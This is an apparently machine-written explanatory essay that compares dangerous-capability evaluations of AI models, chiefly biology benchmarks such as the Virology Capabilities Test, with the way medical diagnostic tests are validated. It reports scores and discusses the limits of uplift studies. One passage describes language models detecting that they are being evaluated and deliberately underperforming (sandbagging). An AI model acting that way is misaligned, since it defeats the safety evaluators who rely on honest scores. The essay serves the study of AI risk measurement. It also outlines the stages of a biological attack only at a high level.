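# Construct validity, measurement accuracy and real-world prediction in dangerous capability evaluations

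## How a diagnostic test is validated and what carries over to AI

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. The usual subjects are biological weapons and cyberattacks. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Evaluators have to give the models tasks because nobody can yet tell exactly what a model will be able to do from its design or training data.

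The tasks take several forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks given to a model and scored automatically or by rubric. The simplest benchmarks are multiple-choice exams. An uplift study is an experiment that compares people with AI access to people without it. Uplift is how much the AI improves performance over a stated alternative, such as the internet alone. Experts also question models by hand over many turns, and some evaluators let a model work on its own in a simulated research environment.

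None of these methods measures the harm itself. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an evaluation as a way of judging, from proxy tasks, whether a system is close to a "capability threshold", a level of ability that would unlock severe harm. In the paper's example, nobody can check whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help, so an evaluator might instead check whether the model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice test on the subject. Because developers also cannot test continuously, they choose a safety buffer, measured in "effective compute" (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) or in months, and pick test results that should show the threshold is still at least that far off.

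The companies that build the models run many of these tests, and so do governments. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) traces how new state institutes, including those of Britain, the United States and Japan, took up evaluation, partly because a pass or a fail can trigger an action that officials have fixed in advance. Outside specialists such as Pattern Labs (cybersecurity) and SecureBio (biology) also design and run tests. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), Gekker, Segal and colleagues, practitioners at Pattern Labs, observe that the field has yet to agree on a definition of a good test.

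Medicine has had to solve a similar problem for its own tests. A doctor wants to know whether a patient has a tumour, but the laboratory reports the concentration of a protein.

### Three kinds of evidence for a blood test

An in vitro diagnostic is a test that examines specimens from the human body, such as blood, to give information about (among other things) disease. In Europe the governing law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/746* (2017), which, as the European Commission notes, has applied since 26 May 2022. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would lighten the burden on manufacturers. Under the regulation a manufacturer first declares an intended purpose: what the test detects, what it is for (screening, diagnosis, monitoring) and, where it matters, in which people. The manufacturer then has to supply evidence on three separate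 points, which the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on general principles of clinical evidence* (2022) calls pillars. (The group consists of representatives of the member states, and its guidance does not bind anyone legally.)

Scientific validity is "the association of an analyte with a clinical condition or a physiological state", where the analyte, or marker, is what the test looks for. If the link between marker and disease is well established, the manufacturer can rely on textbooks and published studies, provided the search includes unfavourable results as well as favourable ones. A new marker, or an existing one used for a new purpose, usually requires new data.

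Analytical performance is "the ability of a device to correctly detect or measure a particular analyte". Here the patient's health does not come into it. The question is only whether the machine gives the right number for what is in the tube, and laboratories break it down further:

- Trueness is how close the average of many measurements comes to an accepted reference value. The remaining gap is the bias.
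- Precision is how little repeated measurements of the same specimen scatter, first under identical conditions (repeatability) and then across laboratories, operators and days (reproducibility).
- The limit of detection is the smallest amount that the test can reliably tell apart from none at all.
- Analytical specificity is the ability to measure the marker when other substances in the specimen might interfere.

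Clinical performance is the ability of a test to "yield results that are correlated with a particular clinical condition" or bodily state, in the people and with the users that the manufacturer has in mind. The most familiar measures compare test results with the truth about each patient. The IMDRF's *Clinical Evidence for IVD Medical Devices* (2026), a draft from the forum in which medical device regulators from different countries coordinate their rules, gives the formulas:

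$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{true positives} + \text{false negatives}} \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{\text{true negatives}}{\text{true negatives} + \text{false positives}}$$

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Calculating either one requires a way to determine who has the disease without relying on the test itself. Clinicians call this the reference standard.

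Predictive values measure how likely a patient's result is to be correct. The positive predictive value is the probability that a person with a positive result has the disease, and the negative predictive value is the probability that a person with a negative result does not. Both depend on how common the disease is among the people tested, so predictive value is "not an intrinsic property of the test", as the IMDRF draft puts it. The same kit will have a much lower positive predictive value in a mass screening programme than in a specialist clinic.

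(The vocabulary has a trap in it. *Analytical* sensitivity concerns small amounts of a substance and *diagnostic* sensitivity concerns patients. An assay can pick up minute traces of a marker and still miss half of the people who are ill.)

### One test, three verdicts

The prostate makes a protein called prostate-specific antigen (PSA), and small amounts of it leak into the blood. Doctors have used PSA for decades to look for prostate cancer.

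PSA has some scientific validity as a marker for prostate cancer, though it is not specific to cancer. Men with prostate cancer have higher PSA levels on average, but so do men with an inflamed prostate or a benign enlargement of the prostate, which is very common in old age.

The PSA test performs well analytically. Hospital laboratories measure PSA at very low concentrations and with good repeatability, and manufacturers can calibrate their kits against an international reference preparation. Kits from different manufacturers still disagree somewhat, but few critics of PSA screening object to the accuracy of the measurement.

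Critics of the PSA test object to its clinical performance. Most men who have a biopsy because of a raised PSA turn out not to have cancer. Missed cancers are harder to count, because doctors seldom biopsy a man with a normal result. Researchers in the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial, a large American study, biopsied 2,950 men whose PSA had never exceeded the customary cut-off of 4 nanograms per millilitre, and found cancer in about 15% of them. Only about one in seven of those cancers looked aggressive under the microscope, so how badly the test failed depends on whether it is meant to detect any prostate cancer or only dangerous ones.

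How well a test works also depends on its purpose. After a surgeon removes the whole prostate, there should be almost no PSA left in the blood, so a later rise is good evidence that the cancer has come back. The test works well for this purpose, even though it uses the same assay and measures the same molecule as in screening.

### The mapping

| In diagnostics | PSA screening | Dangerous capability evaluation |
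|---|---|---|
| Condition | Prostate cancer | Real risk: how likely the model is to bring about serious harm, and how severe that harm would be |
| Marker | Concentration of PSA in the blood | The ability that the evaluator sets out to measure, such as solving problems that come up in virology work |
| Assay | The test kit and the instrument that reads it | The questions or tasks, together with the prompts, tools and grading |
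| Intended use | Deciding whom to send for a biopsy | Deciding whether to release a model, and with what safeguards |
| Reference standard | Biopsy | What people or models achieve in the world, or the nearest thing to it that anyone can observe |

Each pillar becomes a question about an AI evaluation. The construct question (scientific validity) is whether the thing the evaluation is meant to measure relates to real risk. The measurement question (analytical performance) is whether the evaluation measures that thing accurately and repeatably. The prediction question (clinical performance) is whether scores predict what people or models achieve in the real world.

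Whether an evaluation measures the right construct depends on how harm would come about. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that an impressive skill is not necessarily dangerous. He considers a capability dangerous when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. If would-be attackers fail mainly because they lack hands-on laboratory skill, a benchmark of textbook biology measures something that was not holding them back. A rising score would then be little evidence of greater danger, even if the evaluator measured it carefully.

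Most of the laboratory's vocabulary carries over to the question of measurement accuracy in AI evaluations. Elicitation, the effort made through prompts, tools or further training to bring out a model's full ability, mainly affects trueness. Weak elicitation makes every score too low, and repeating the test does not reveal the error. Leaked answers can make scores too high, since a model that met the questions in its training data may simply remember them. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* discusses both problems and treats scores as typically a lower bound on ability, because a motivated user with time and money can probably get more out of a model than a standard test run does. Refusals act rather like an interfering substance, because a model that declines to answer gets the same mark as one that does not know. Precision suffers because a model may answer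 the same question differently on two runs, and because human graders disagree. A test also has a measuring range. If it is so hard that every model scores near zero, it cannot separate weak models from middling ones, and if models get nearly everything right, it cannot separate strong models from stronger ones.

Uplift studies fit in two places in the table. A study of people working in a wet lab (a laboratory for physical biological work rather than computer work) can serve as the reference standard for a benchmark, by showing whether the models that score higher also help people more. When the outcome of interest is an actual attack, the same study is another test whose relevance has to be argued for, because its participants are volunteers rather than determined attackers and their tasks are harmless stand-ins.

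This mapping is an analogy and has no regulatory standing, since the regulation governs tests on specimens from the human body. Several writers have drawn similar comparisons. SecureBio likens evaluations to in vitro studies in drug discovery, which are cheaper than a clinical trial and more informative than reasoning about mechanisms alone. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) borrows the word "sensitivity" and defines it mathematically as a function $r(y)$, the rate at which testers detect that a system can reach danger level $y$, leaving aside any tests for levels above $y$. In *Verification, Validation, and Clinical Reality*, the blogger drchoma describes a scheme from digital health with a view to medical AI. Developers first verify a device's sensor, then validate the algorithm that turns the sensor's data into a reading, and finally check that the reading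 means something for patients. The IMDRF draft applies the three pillars to AI used as the diagnostic test, such as software that looks for cancer cells in pathology slides, whereas in a dangerous capability evaluation the AI is in the patient's position.

### Where the analogy strains

A urologist who doubts a PSA result can order a biopsy, but there is no equivalent check for a dangerous capability evaluation, because the decisive experiment would be the catastrophe itself. Real incidents could provide evidence, but they are rare, and even one might settle little. SecureBio expects the first offenders to be people who were nearly capable of an attack without AI, which would make it hard to prove that the AI was decisive. Investigations of biological attacks are also slow. The inquiries into the American anthrax letters of 2001 and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo took years.

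Diagnostics regulators face a milder form of this problem. According to the IMDRF draft, the maker of a novel test may be unable to demonstrate trueness because no reference material or method exists. The maker can then compare the test with another well-documented method. The Medical Device Coordination Group also allows a composite reference standard, which combines several indicators. If nothing suitable exists, the IMDRF draft calls for a clinical study against current medical practice. For AI-based diagnostics, where it may be unclear what the software is detecting, the draft allows the weight of the evidence to shift from analytical to clinical performance. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities can rarely make the same shift, because the prediction question is the hardest of the three to get data on. SecureBio estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars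 to develop, while an uplift study with enough participants costs millions.

Sensitivity is also hard to estimate for AI evaluations because there are too few models to test. Sensitivity is a proportion, so a laboratory needs many patients who certainly have the disease to estimate it. Developers release a modest number of leading models each year, many of them closely related, and no one has a collection of models known to be dangerous to try a test on. For the same reason, it is hard to estimate the error rate of a rule-out, the use of a poor score as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The prostate trial could count the cancers its test missed because men with normal results also had biopsies. The equivalent for AI would be to run expensive human studies on models that had just passed as harmless.

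A language model can also detect signs that it is being evaluated and behave differently, whereas PSA molecules are the same whether or not anyone measures them. Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, would produce a low score that looks just like a real lack of ability. Analytical performance in the medical sense has no counterpart to this problem, and repeating the test more times would not help. SecureBio points out that once a high score brings burdensome obligations, a developer could also suppress its model's performance on the test while the underlying ability kept growing. Makers of diagnostics have commercial interests too, and European law addresses these partly through outside inspection. The European Commission counts a larger role for independent assessment bodies among the regulation's main advances.

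Finally, a tumour is in the patient, but the risk from a model also depends on who uses it, what they already know, what equipment they can get and what defences they meet. A model that is of little use to a novice (a participant with little or no training in the tested field) might be of great use to a trained biologist, or the other way round. Diagnostic tests have a weaker version of this problem. A recital to the European Union's regulation says that a test's benefit lies in providing accurate information, while the patient's outcome depends on what further diagnosis and treatment are available. But doctors are usually trying to help the patient, whereas an attacker is looking for whatever the evaluator overlooked. The risk from a model also changes after release, as users find new tools for it and defenders patch systems or stockpile vaccines. Makers of diagnostic tests have to keep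 collecting data for a related reason. The Medical Device Coordination Group gives the example of a virus that mutates until an existing assay no longer detects it.

### "Construct validity" in the wide and the narrow sense

Psychologists faced the same difficulties long before AI, since nobody can observe intelligence or depression directly either. They call such an attribute a construct. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out construct validity for tests of attributes that no single observation defines. The tester states how the attribute should relate to other things, then checks whether the scores relate to them in that way. Samuel Messick later broadened the term to cover nearly all evidence about what a score means, including the consequences of using it. In that broad sense, it covers all three of the questions above.

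Researchers have since brought this theory to AI benchmarks. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, draw on both traditions but decline to put everything under one heading. They separate five forms of validity:

- content validity, whether the test covers all the relevant cases;
- criterion validity, whether scores agree with an accepted standard or predict later outcomes;
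- construct validity, whether the test captures the intended attribute;
- external validity, whether results hold in other settings;
- consequential validity, whether the evaluation takes account of what its use does in the world.

Their running example is a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is fair evidence that the model can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert, because reasoning includes much that olympiad problems don't test. The wider the gap between what the evaluator measured and what somebody claims, the more evidence the claim needs, so an evaluation may support a smaller claim even if it fails to support a large one.

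*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) expresses the same idea as a formula, $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$. Measurements $M$ on a set of models $F$ support an inference $I$ only together with assumptions $A$, and validation means stating those assumptions and looking for evidence for and against them. The most modest inference is from a score on these questions to the expected score on new questions of the same kind. Its assumptions are well understood: the test data must be independent of the model (no training on the answers), and the questions must be a large enough set of independent random draws from one population. An inference about harm needs assumptions that random sampling cannot justify, for example that what makes the questions hard is also what stops attackers.

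Philosophers disagree about whether validity is a property of an instrument or its results, which holds when, for instance, the attribute causes the scores, or a property of how the scores are interpreted or used. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two accounts as complementary and work with the second. Diagnostics regulators in effect do the same, because they judge a test against the purpose its manufacturer has declared. The PSA test is a good example of why this makes sense, since nobody can sensibly say whether it is valid without knowing what it is for.

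Researchers can get evidence on whether benchmarks of harmless abilities predict real-world performance. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) objects that people accept medical benchmarks because the questions look right, and proposes checking them against real clinical data, as psychologists would check a depression questionnaire. Hospitals have a lot of this data, but there is no comparable archive of attempted attacks with AI.

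The term is used even more loosely in debates about dangerous capabilities. The critics SecureBio responds to say that benchmarks lack construct validity, meaning both that the benchmarks miss the real obstacles an attacker faces and that nobody has shown that scores track success in a laboratory. Better questions might fix the first problem, but the second requires an experiment with people. From here on, "construct question" therefore has only the narrow sense that corresponds to scientific validity. If one term covered everything, a test like PSA could only be called good or bad, and readers could not see which part had failed.

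### Reading the results of an uplift study

Uplift studies report their findings in the same terms as clinical trials. In an invented example, 100 people attempt a task with an AI model and 100 attempt it with only the internet; 20 succeed with the model and 10 without it.

The risk ratio is the success rate in one group divided by the rate in the other, here 20% over 10%, or 2. "Risk" is the medical term for the probability of an outcome, good or bad. The odds ratio divides one group's odds (successes divided by failures) by the other's, here 20/80 over 10/90, or 2.25. The two ratios are close when success is rare and differ more when it is common, so an odds ratio of 5 does not mean that people were five times as likely to succeed.

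A confidence interval is a range of values around such an estimate. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. For the risk ratio of 2 above, the interval runs from about 0.99 to about 4. A ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups, so the results from these 200 people are compatible with anything from no uplift to a quadrupling of the success rate.

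Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if that effect exists. With 100 people in each group and true success rates of 20% and 10%, the power at the usual 5% significance level is only about one half. To reach 80%, the level most trial designers aim for, the researchers would need about 200 people in each group. A finding of "no significant difference" from the smaller study would be weak evidence of safety, because a study of that size would miss a real doubling of the success rate about half the time.

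## The Virology Capabilities Test and whether laboratory knowledge tracks risk

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a benchmark of 322 questions about practical problems in experiments with viruses. SecureBio built it with the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Jasper Götting and colleagues published it in 2025. Developers now run all or part of it on many new models. Its makers tried harder than most to measure knowledge that an attacker might lack, so its construct validity is more interesting to examine than that of a textbook biology test.

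### How the test was built

SecureBio describes how it built the Virology Capabilities Test in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. It recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience (nearly six years on average), partly by approaching people at a virology conference. Sixty-eight of them contributed more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question in a double-blind process. Non-experts then tried to answer the questions using web search, and SecureBio removed the ones they could answer. Of the 322 questions left, 221 include an image and 101 are text only.

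The questions cover dual-use virology methods (useful for vaccines, for example, but also for harm) and closely related methods. SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology, along with a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous.

A question describes an experiment and its result, then lists several statements about what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's Cai (2025) explains in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that the model has to work out which factors matter. In this format, called multiple-response, any number of the statements may be true, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false one.

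This strict rule lowers scores a lot. Suppose a question has five statements and a person judges each one correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of earning the mark is then $p^5$. Someone who judges 75% of individual statements correctly would score about 24%, someone who judges 90% correctly would score 59%, and someone who tosses a coin for each statement would score 3%. Real errors aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide, but a person who scores in the twenties may still know the subject fairly well.

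For the expert baseline, SecureBio asked virologists to declare their areas of expertise and gave each of them questions from those areas. The virologists averaged 22.1%. The best model in 2025, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8% on the whole test. It also outperformed 94% of the virologists when SecureBio compared it with each of them on the questions that person had been given. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had already outscored the median expert.

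Models have since scored well above that. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports a score of about 61% for OpenAI's latest flagship, both on the original test and on VCT-v2, a revision that is harder to pass by shortcuts. GPT-6 Astra, the model's predecessor, scored about three percentage points lower. The 61% comes from a version with OpenAI's biological filters switched off and excludes questions the model refused to answer. It is therefore a better measure of what the model knows than of what an ordinary user would get from it.

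The answer key to the Virology Capabilities Test records what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse than it expected at identifying the consensus of their field, while the models are surprisingly good at it because they have absorbed traces of many experts' knowledge. The models outperformed single virologists who answered without help from colleagues. Working virologists seldom face such problems alone, since they can show colleagues their pictures and ask what to try next, so outperforming a virology laboratory would be harder.

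### From a good answer to an attack

A good answer to a troubleshooting question harms nobody by itself. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, set out the steps in between, using a model of biological risk by Sandberg and Nelson (2020). Somebody forms a malicious or reckless intention and settles on a biological idea. They turn the idea into data such as a genome, turn the data into a live organism, culture and test it, and disperse it. Peppin and colleagues add that the person needs materials, equipment and specialised skill along the way. Grouped into five links, the chain looks like this:

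| Link | What it requires | What the VCT covers |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | A person or group willing to cause mass harm | Nothing |
| Acquisition | Materials, equipment and somewhere to work | Nothing |
| Hands-on work | Manual technique, and the judgement to see why an experiment failed | The judgement, in written form |
| Scale-up | Producing more than a laboratory sample | Nothing directly, though some of the same laboratory problems may recur |
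| Release | Dispersing the agent so that it reaches people | Nothing |

So the test covers about half of one link, but it can still be relevant to risk, provided that better advice makes that link more likely to hold. If an attack needs every link to hold, its probability is the product of the five links' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier links having held. Doubling any one of them therefore doubles the probability of the attack.

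Whether a model's laboratory knowledge tracks risk depends on who uses the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hands-on work succeeds only when a person has the manual technique and can find the fault when an experiment fails. A novice with a 5% chance of managing the technique and a 40% chance of finding the fault succeeds 2% of the time. If a model raises fault-finding to 80%, the novice's success rate doubles to 4%. A trained biologist with an 80% chance on technique, whose fault-finding rises from 60% to the same 80%, would go from 48% to 64%. The novice has the larger risk ratio (2 versus 1.33), but the biologist gains more percentage points (16 versus 2).

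On this reasoning, a high VCT score is more worrying when a model's users already have some laboratory training than when they are complete beginners. That group of trained people is fairly small. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to materials needed for an attack.

### What the tests leave out and what else they pick up

Psychologists distinguish two ways a test can miss its construct, using terms that Samuel Messick made standard. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of what it is supposed to measure, as a driving test would if it were held entirely in an empty car park. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores go up or down for reasons unrelated to the construct. If a driving test's instructions were written in difficult legal English, for example, it would partly measure reading.

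If the VCT's construct is the ability to help someone whose virology experiment has failed, the test underrepresents it. As Cai acknowledges, the test covers only a single exchange, whereas real troubleshooting goes back and forth over days. The virologist who wrote each question has also already picked out the relevant facts and omitted most of the others, which a beginner may not be able to do. The web-search filter removed problems that non-experts could look up, and these may well include many of the ones that stop people in practice. The remaining questions represent hard, obscure problems well but are probably a poor sample of the full range.

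Scores also include some irrelevant variance. A list of statements gives a skilled test-taker clues that a failed experiment doesn't, and SecureBio presumably had a problem like this in mind when it made VCT-v2 more resistant to shortcuts. Images complicate comparisons, because a model that can't read them can only take the 101 text questions. For example, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results on only the text questions for a Meta model built for programming. The model did no better than other open models but roughly matched the human experts. The score alone can't show whether the model had learned a good deal of virology from general text or whether general reasoning and skill with the format account for part of the result.

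Both problems are worse in the two other biology benchmarks that developers use most. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is a broad set of multiple-choice questions meant to test whether a model would be a useful research assistant. Its parts include SeqQA (manipulating biological sequences), FigQA (interpreting figures) and ProtocolQA. FutureHouse created each ProtocolQA question by changing or removing a step in a published laboratory procedure. The model reads about the bad result and picks the correction.

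In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) doubt that these planted errors resemble the mistakes people make. They also point out that an attacker could look up the correct procedure. A model might also remember the original from its training data and notice the mismatch without understanding the experiment. LAB-Bench was never designed to measure dangerous abilities, so some of this criticism applies to the developers who use it for that purpose.

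The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is even further from laboratory work. Its four-option questions test knowledge that comes before or alongside dangerous knowledge, with 1,273 in biology, 408 in chemistry and a further section on cybersecurity. It leaves out anything too sensitive to publish. Ho and Berg thought many of the questions read like a science quiz, possibly because the benchmark was built largely to help researchers develop "unlearning", the removal of hazardous knowledge from a model.

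The AI company Reflection ran the chemistry part on its own model, Beam, and several others for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Each model's answer was the letter from A to D to which it assigned the highest probability, so it didn't have to write anything. Random guessing gives 25%. Beam scored 62.4%, so if it guessed at random whenever it couldn't answer, it could answer about half the questions ($(0.624-0.25)/0.75 \approx 0.5$). The other models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%. Reflection cautions that higher accuracy does not demonstrate an operational ability to make chemical weapons, and that the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can apply its knowledge in a task with many steps.

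### The case for testing practical knowledge

The best argument for the VCT is that SecureBio designed its questions around an obstacle facing people outside laboratories. Much of the knowledge that makes experiments work is missing from textbooks, and researchers share it in lab meetings and corridor conversations that outsiders have no access to. SecureBio collected the problems that practising virologists thought a person would be most likely to fail at without experienced guidance. If a model can supply that guidance, it weakens a real constraint, which was Musheno's criterion for a dangerous capability. For this reason, Ho and Berg, who are sceptical about benchmarks in general, consider the VCT substantially more informative than LAB-Bench or WMDP.

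One objection is that only somebody with considerable expertise could ask such detailed questions in the first place. SecureBio grants that this is partly right. Its reply is that tutorials, manuals and the same patient AI models can bring a newcomer to the point of getting stuck, and the VCT covers what happens next. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how people learn, and the VCT contains no evidence for it because no learner takes part. (Scale AI and SecureBio have since tested novices on benchmark questions with and without AI.)

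Work by biosecurity researchers also supports organising the test around methods. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, argues that evaluators should test for capabilities instead of working from lists of named pathogens, because such lists go out of date as technology changes and can create an unwarranted sense of security. It recommends starting with abilities that could lead to outbreaks of transmissible disease, since these could do the most harm. The paper is about models trained on biological data, but its reasoning applies fairly well to chatbots. The VCT follows the recommendation to test capabilities better than the recommendation to start with the most harmful ones. Its techniques are standard ones that researchers use every day for good purposes, and SecureBio says that the test "does not measure hazardousness per se".

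SecureBio also asked some of its participants whether a model that matched their own performance on such problems would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but none of them was using language models at work, so their forecast is weak evidence. It does suggest that these experts thought the questions tested something important.

### The critics

Ho and Berg looked at the biological evaluations of eight AI companies in June 2025. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models already scored near the maximum on most public benchmarks, with the VCT as the main exception. Ho and Berg object mainly that benchmarks almost always leave out real-world complications. They conclude that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is "highly ambiguous".

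This asymmetry makes sense if the tested ability is necessary for an attack but not sufficient. A model without it can't help, and a model with it might or might not. But troubleshooting advice is necessary only for a person who would otherwise get stuck. An attacker with years of training may want something else from a model, such as help with planning, and a low VCT score would say little about that. So the VCT supports a rule-out for one kind of help to one kind of user. (The low score would also have to be accurate, which depends on elicitation.)

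Ho and Berg then consider what the strongest sceptics would still find missing, including somatic tacit knowledge, the physical skill that people acquire only by doing. No written test measures it. Ho and Berg suspect that the sceptics overstate its importance, because expert virologists do not single it out as the main bottleneck and other kinds of tacit knowledge can be put into words. Anyone who thought that AI could not acquire any kind of tacit knowledge should have changed their mind at least a little when the VCT results came out. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that bad advice from the models was also a barrier for novices.

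Existing benchmarks also barely address infrastructure. A suitable laboratory is expensive and hard to set up without anybody noticing. The counterargument is that many people already have legitimate access to such laboratories, so this obstacle would mainly stop outsiders. Ho and Berg find no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but also no good grounds for ruling it out. On that basis, they think Anthropic was largely justified in adding stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

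Peppin and colleagues go further, arguing that access to information is usually only an early stage of the chain and that they know of no study that has connected it empirically to the later stages. They want evaluators to analyse the whole chain, including materials, skills and facilities, instead of concentrating on models' knowledge. They concluded that existing models posed no immediate risk, but they relied on studies of systems such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so this conclusion is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Their argument for analysing the whole chain still holds because it doesn't depend on which model is evaluated.

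The VCT does address part of it, however. Peppin and colleagues list a deep understanding of laboratory procedures among the "formidable barriers", and the VCT was designed a few months later to test roughly that. It moved the measurement one step along the chain, from facts about pathogens to advice on experiments. The remaining disagreement is about how much that step matters when the rest of the chain is unchanged.

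### How the VCT compares with other benchmarks

AI benchmarks are often only weakly linked to what they are meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. They searched 46,114 articles for keywords, filtered the results with the help of a language model, and divided the remaining articles among 29 expert reviewers, who answered a fixed list of questions about each benchmark. They use "construct validity" in its broad sense.

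About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and about a third compared models with a human baseline. Some evidence that the benchmark measured what its authors said it did appeared in 53% of the articles. These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement, and when two reviewers coded the same article they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Most of the benchmarks were unrelated to dangerous capabilities.

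The paper's recommendations are still a useful checklist for the VCT. One is to define the phenomenon and state what the test excludes, and SecureBio does both. Another is to control for skills the test isn't about, such as coping with an answer format. VCT-v2 is a step in that direction, and so is the option of posing the questions in open-ended form. A third is to use tasks that represent the whole range of the phenomenon. The VCT compares well with the field overall, but it is weakest on this third point, because nobody has a catalogue of the problems that stop people in virology laboratories, which would be needed to draw a fair sample.

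### Separating capability from score

Bean and colleagues judged benchmarks by reading about them. Kearns (2025), one of the co-authors, tries to assess construct validity from the scores themselves in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Kearns treats each benchmark as a noisy indicator of underlying abilities, which a statistical model fitted to many benchmarks at once might recover.

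Psychologists do this with latent factor models. In these models, an unobserved verbal ability explains why people who do well on one vocabulary test also do well on others, and whatever it doesn't explain in each score counts as measurement error. The method is harder to apply to language models because larger ones do better at almost everything, so the main "ability" it finds mostly reflects size.

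Computer scientists use a different method, observational scaling laws, which compresses a table of benchmark scores into a few numbers per model and uses them to predict performance on other tasks. These numbers again mostly reflect model size. The method doesn't account for measurement error, so what it treats as capabilities partly reflects the quirks of particular benchmarks.

Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two. In simplified form, with one capability, it has two equations:

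$$c_i = \gamma \log N_i + u_i \qquad\qquad y_{ij} = \lambda_j c_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $N_i$ is the size of model $i$ in parameters, $c_i$ is its capability and $y_{ij}$ is its score on benchmark $j$. In the first equation, capability depends on size, with coefficient $\gamma$, and on $u_i$, the part that size doesn't explain. In the second, the score depends on capability and on measurement error $\varepsilon_{ij}$, and $\lambda_j$ is how strongly benchmark $j$ reflects the capability. The full statistical model has several capabilities, and each benchmark can reflect them to different degrees.

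Kearns fitted all three kinds of model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The structured model fitted the data better than the latent factor model after he accounted for complexity, and the factor that had acted as a proxy for size disappeared. The structured model also predicted scores on benchmarks it had not been fitted to more accurately than the scaling-law approach did.

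Accounting for model size could help explain why a programming model kept up with virologists on the VCT. Scores on virology and programming tests will both rise as models grow, so a plain correlation between them proves little. Researchers could check whether, after controlling for size, the VCT and other virology tests still correlate with each other but not with programming tests. If they do, the VCT measures something specific to virology; otherwise, it largely measures general capability.

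Some of the data already exist. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models on eight biology benchmarks, ten times each. SecureBio now publishes scores from nine companies' models on more than a dozen measures, all produced by the same procedure. It currently summarises them in a single "Bio Capabilities Index", which is convenient but hides the differences that Kearns's method is meant to detect. GPT-6.2 Astra, for instance, improved on the VCT but scored lower on a test of molecular biology.

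This would be difficult in practice, though. The leading companies generally don't publish the size of their models, so researchers would have to use rough estimates of training compute instead. A few dozen models, many of them closely related, are also a small sample for separating several capabilities. A simple version with one general factor and one virology-specific factor might be feasible, and it would test the VCT better than anyone's impression of its questions.

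A successful fit could show that the VCT measures a distinct skill in virology, but it would not provide evidence that the skill makes harm more likely, because every column in the table is a benchmark score. To get that evidence, researchers would need a column recording how far people got in a laboratory with each model's help.

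## SecureBio's pre-release test of GPT-5.5 and the accuracy of scores

Relating benchmark scores to laboratory results makes sense only if the scores are accurate. SecureBio's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is a useful case for examining accuracy because SecureBio published error margins and refusal rates along with the scores.

SecureBio had access to two checkpoints (saved versions of a model still in development) from 2 to 9 April 2026. During that week OpenAI's biological content filter, a separate system that blocks hazardous requests, was off. The model's own trained tendency to refuse remained. SecureBio gave the later checkpoint four static question sets, at its highest reasoning setting:

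| Question set | What it covers | Score | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical problems in virology | 52.0% ± 0.3% | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs | 56.2% ± 0.5% | None |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on pathogens of high concern | 64.7% ± 0.2% | 0.1% |
| World Class Biology | Rare specialist knowledge, with free-form answers | 53.2% ± 0.6% | 4.9% |

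SecureBio placed the GPT-5.5 checkpoint in the 100th percentile of human experts on all four question sets. On the virology test, it outscored every model SecureBio had tried, and only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had previously beaten all the experts. On the other three sets, a few older models scored higher on the questions they answered, but they all refused a substantial share of the questions.

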